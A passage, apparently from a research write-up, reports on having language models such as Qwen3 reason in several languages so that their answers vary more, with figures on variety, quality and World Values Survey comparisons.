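Hebrew, Norwegian and Occitan added the most variety, and Chinese and Malay were among the languages that added the least. Languages whose internal representations in the model were further from those of English generally added more variety. Quality, as rated by GPT-4o mini, fell by one or two points out of 100. With Qwen3 8B, mixing languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as many different answers as thinking in English at a temperature of 2.

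Even the best of these models repeated itself in about half of its 15 answers, and Xu and Zhang had no human answers for comparison. They compared the method with others on questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs. They scored the spread of a model's answers from 0 (all the same) to 100 (spread evenly over the options). Qwen3 8B scored 40 when it reasoned in English at the usual temperature of 0.6, and 39 at a temperature of 1. It scored 53 when they asked for novel answers, 52 when they translated the question into 15 languages, and 59 when it reasoned in 15 languages. With the larger Qwen3 32B, asking for novel answers did best.
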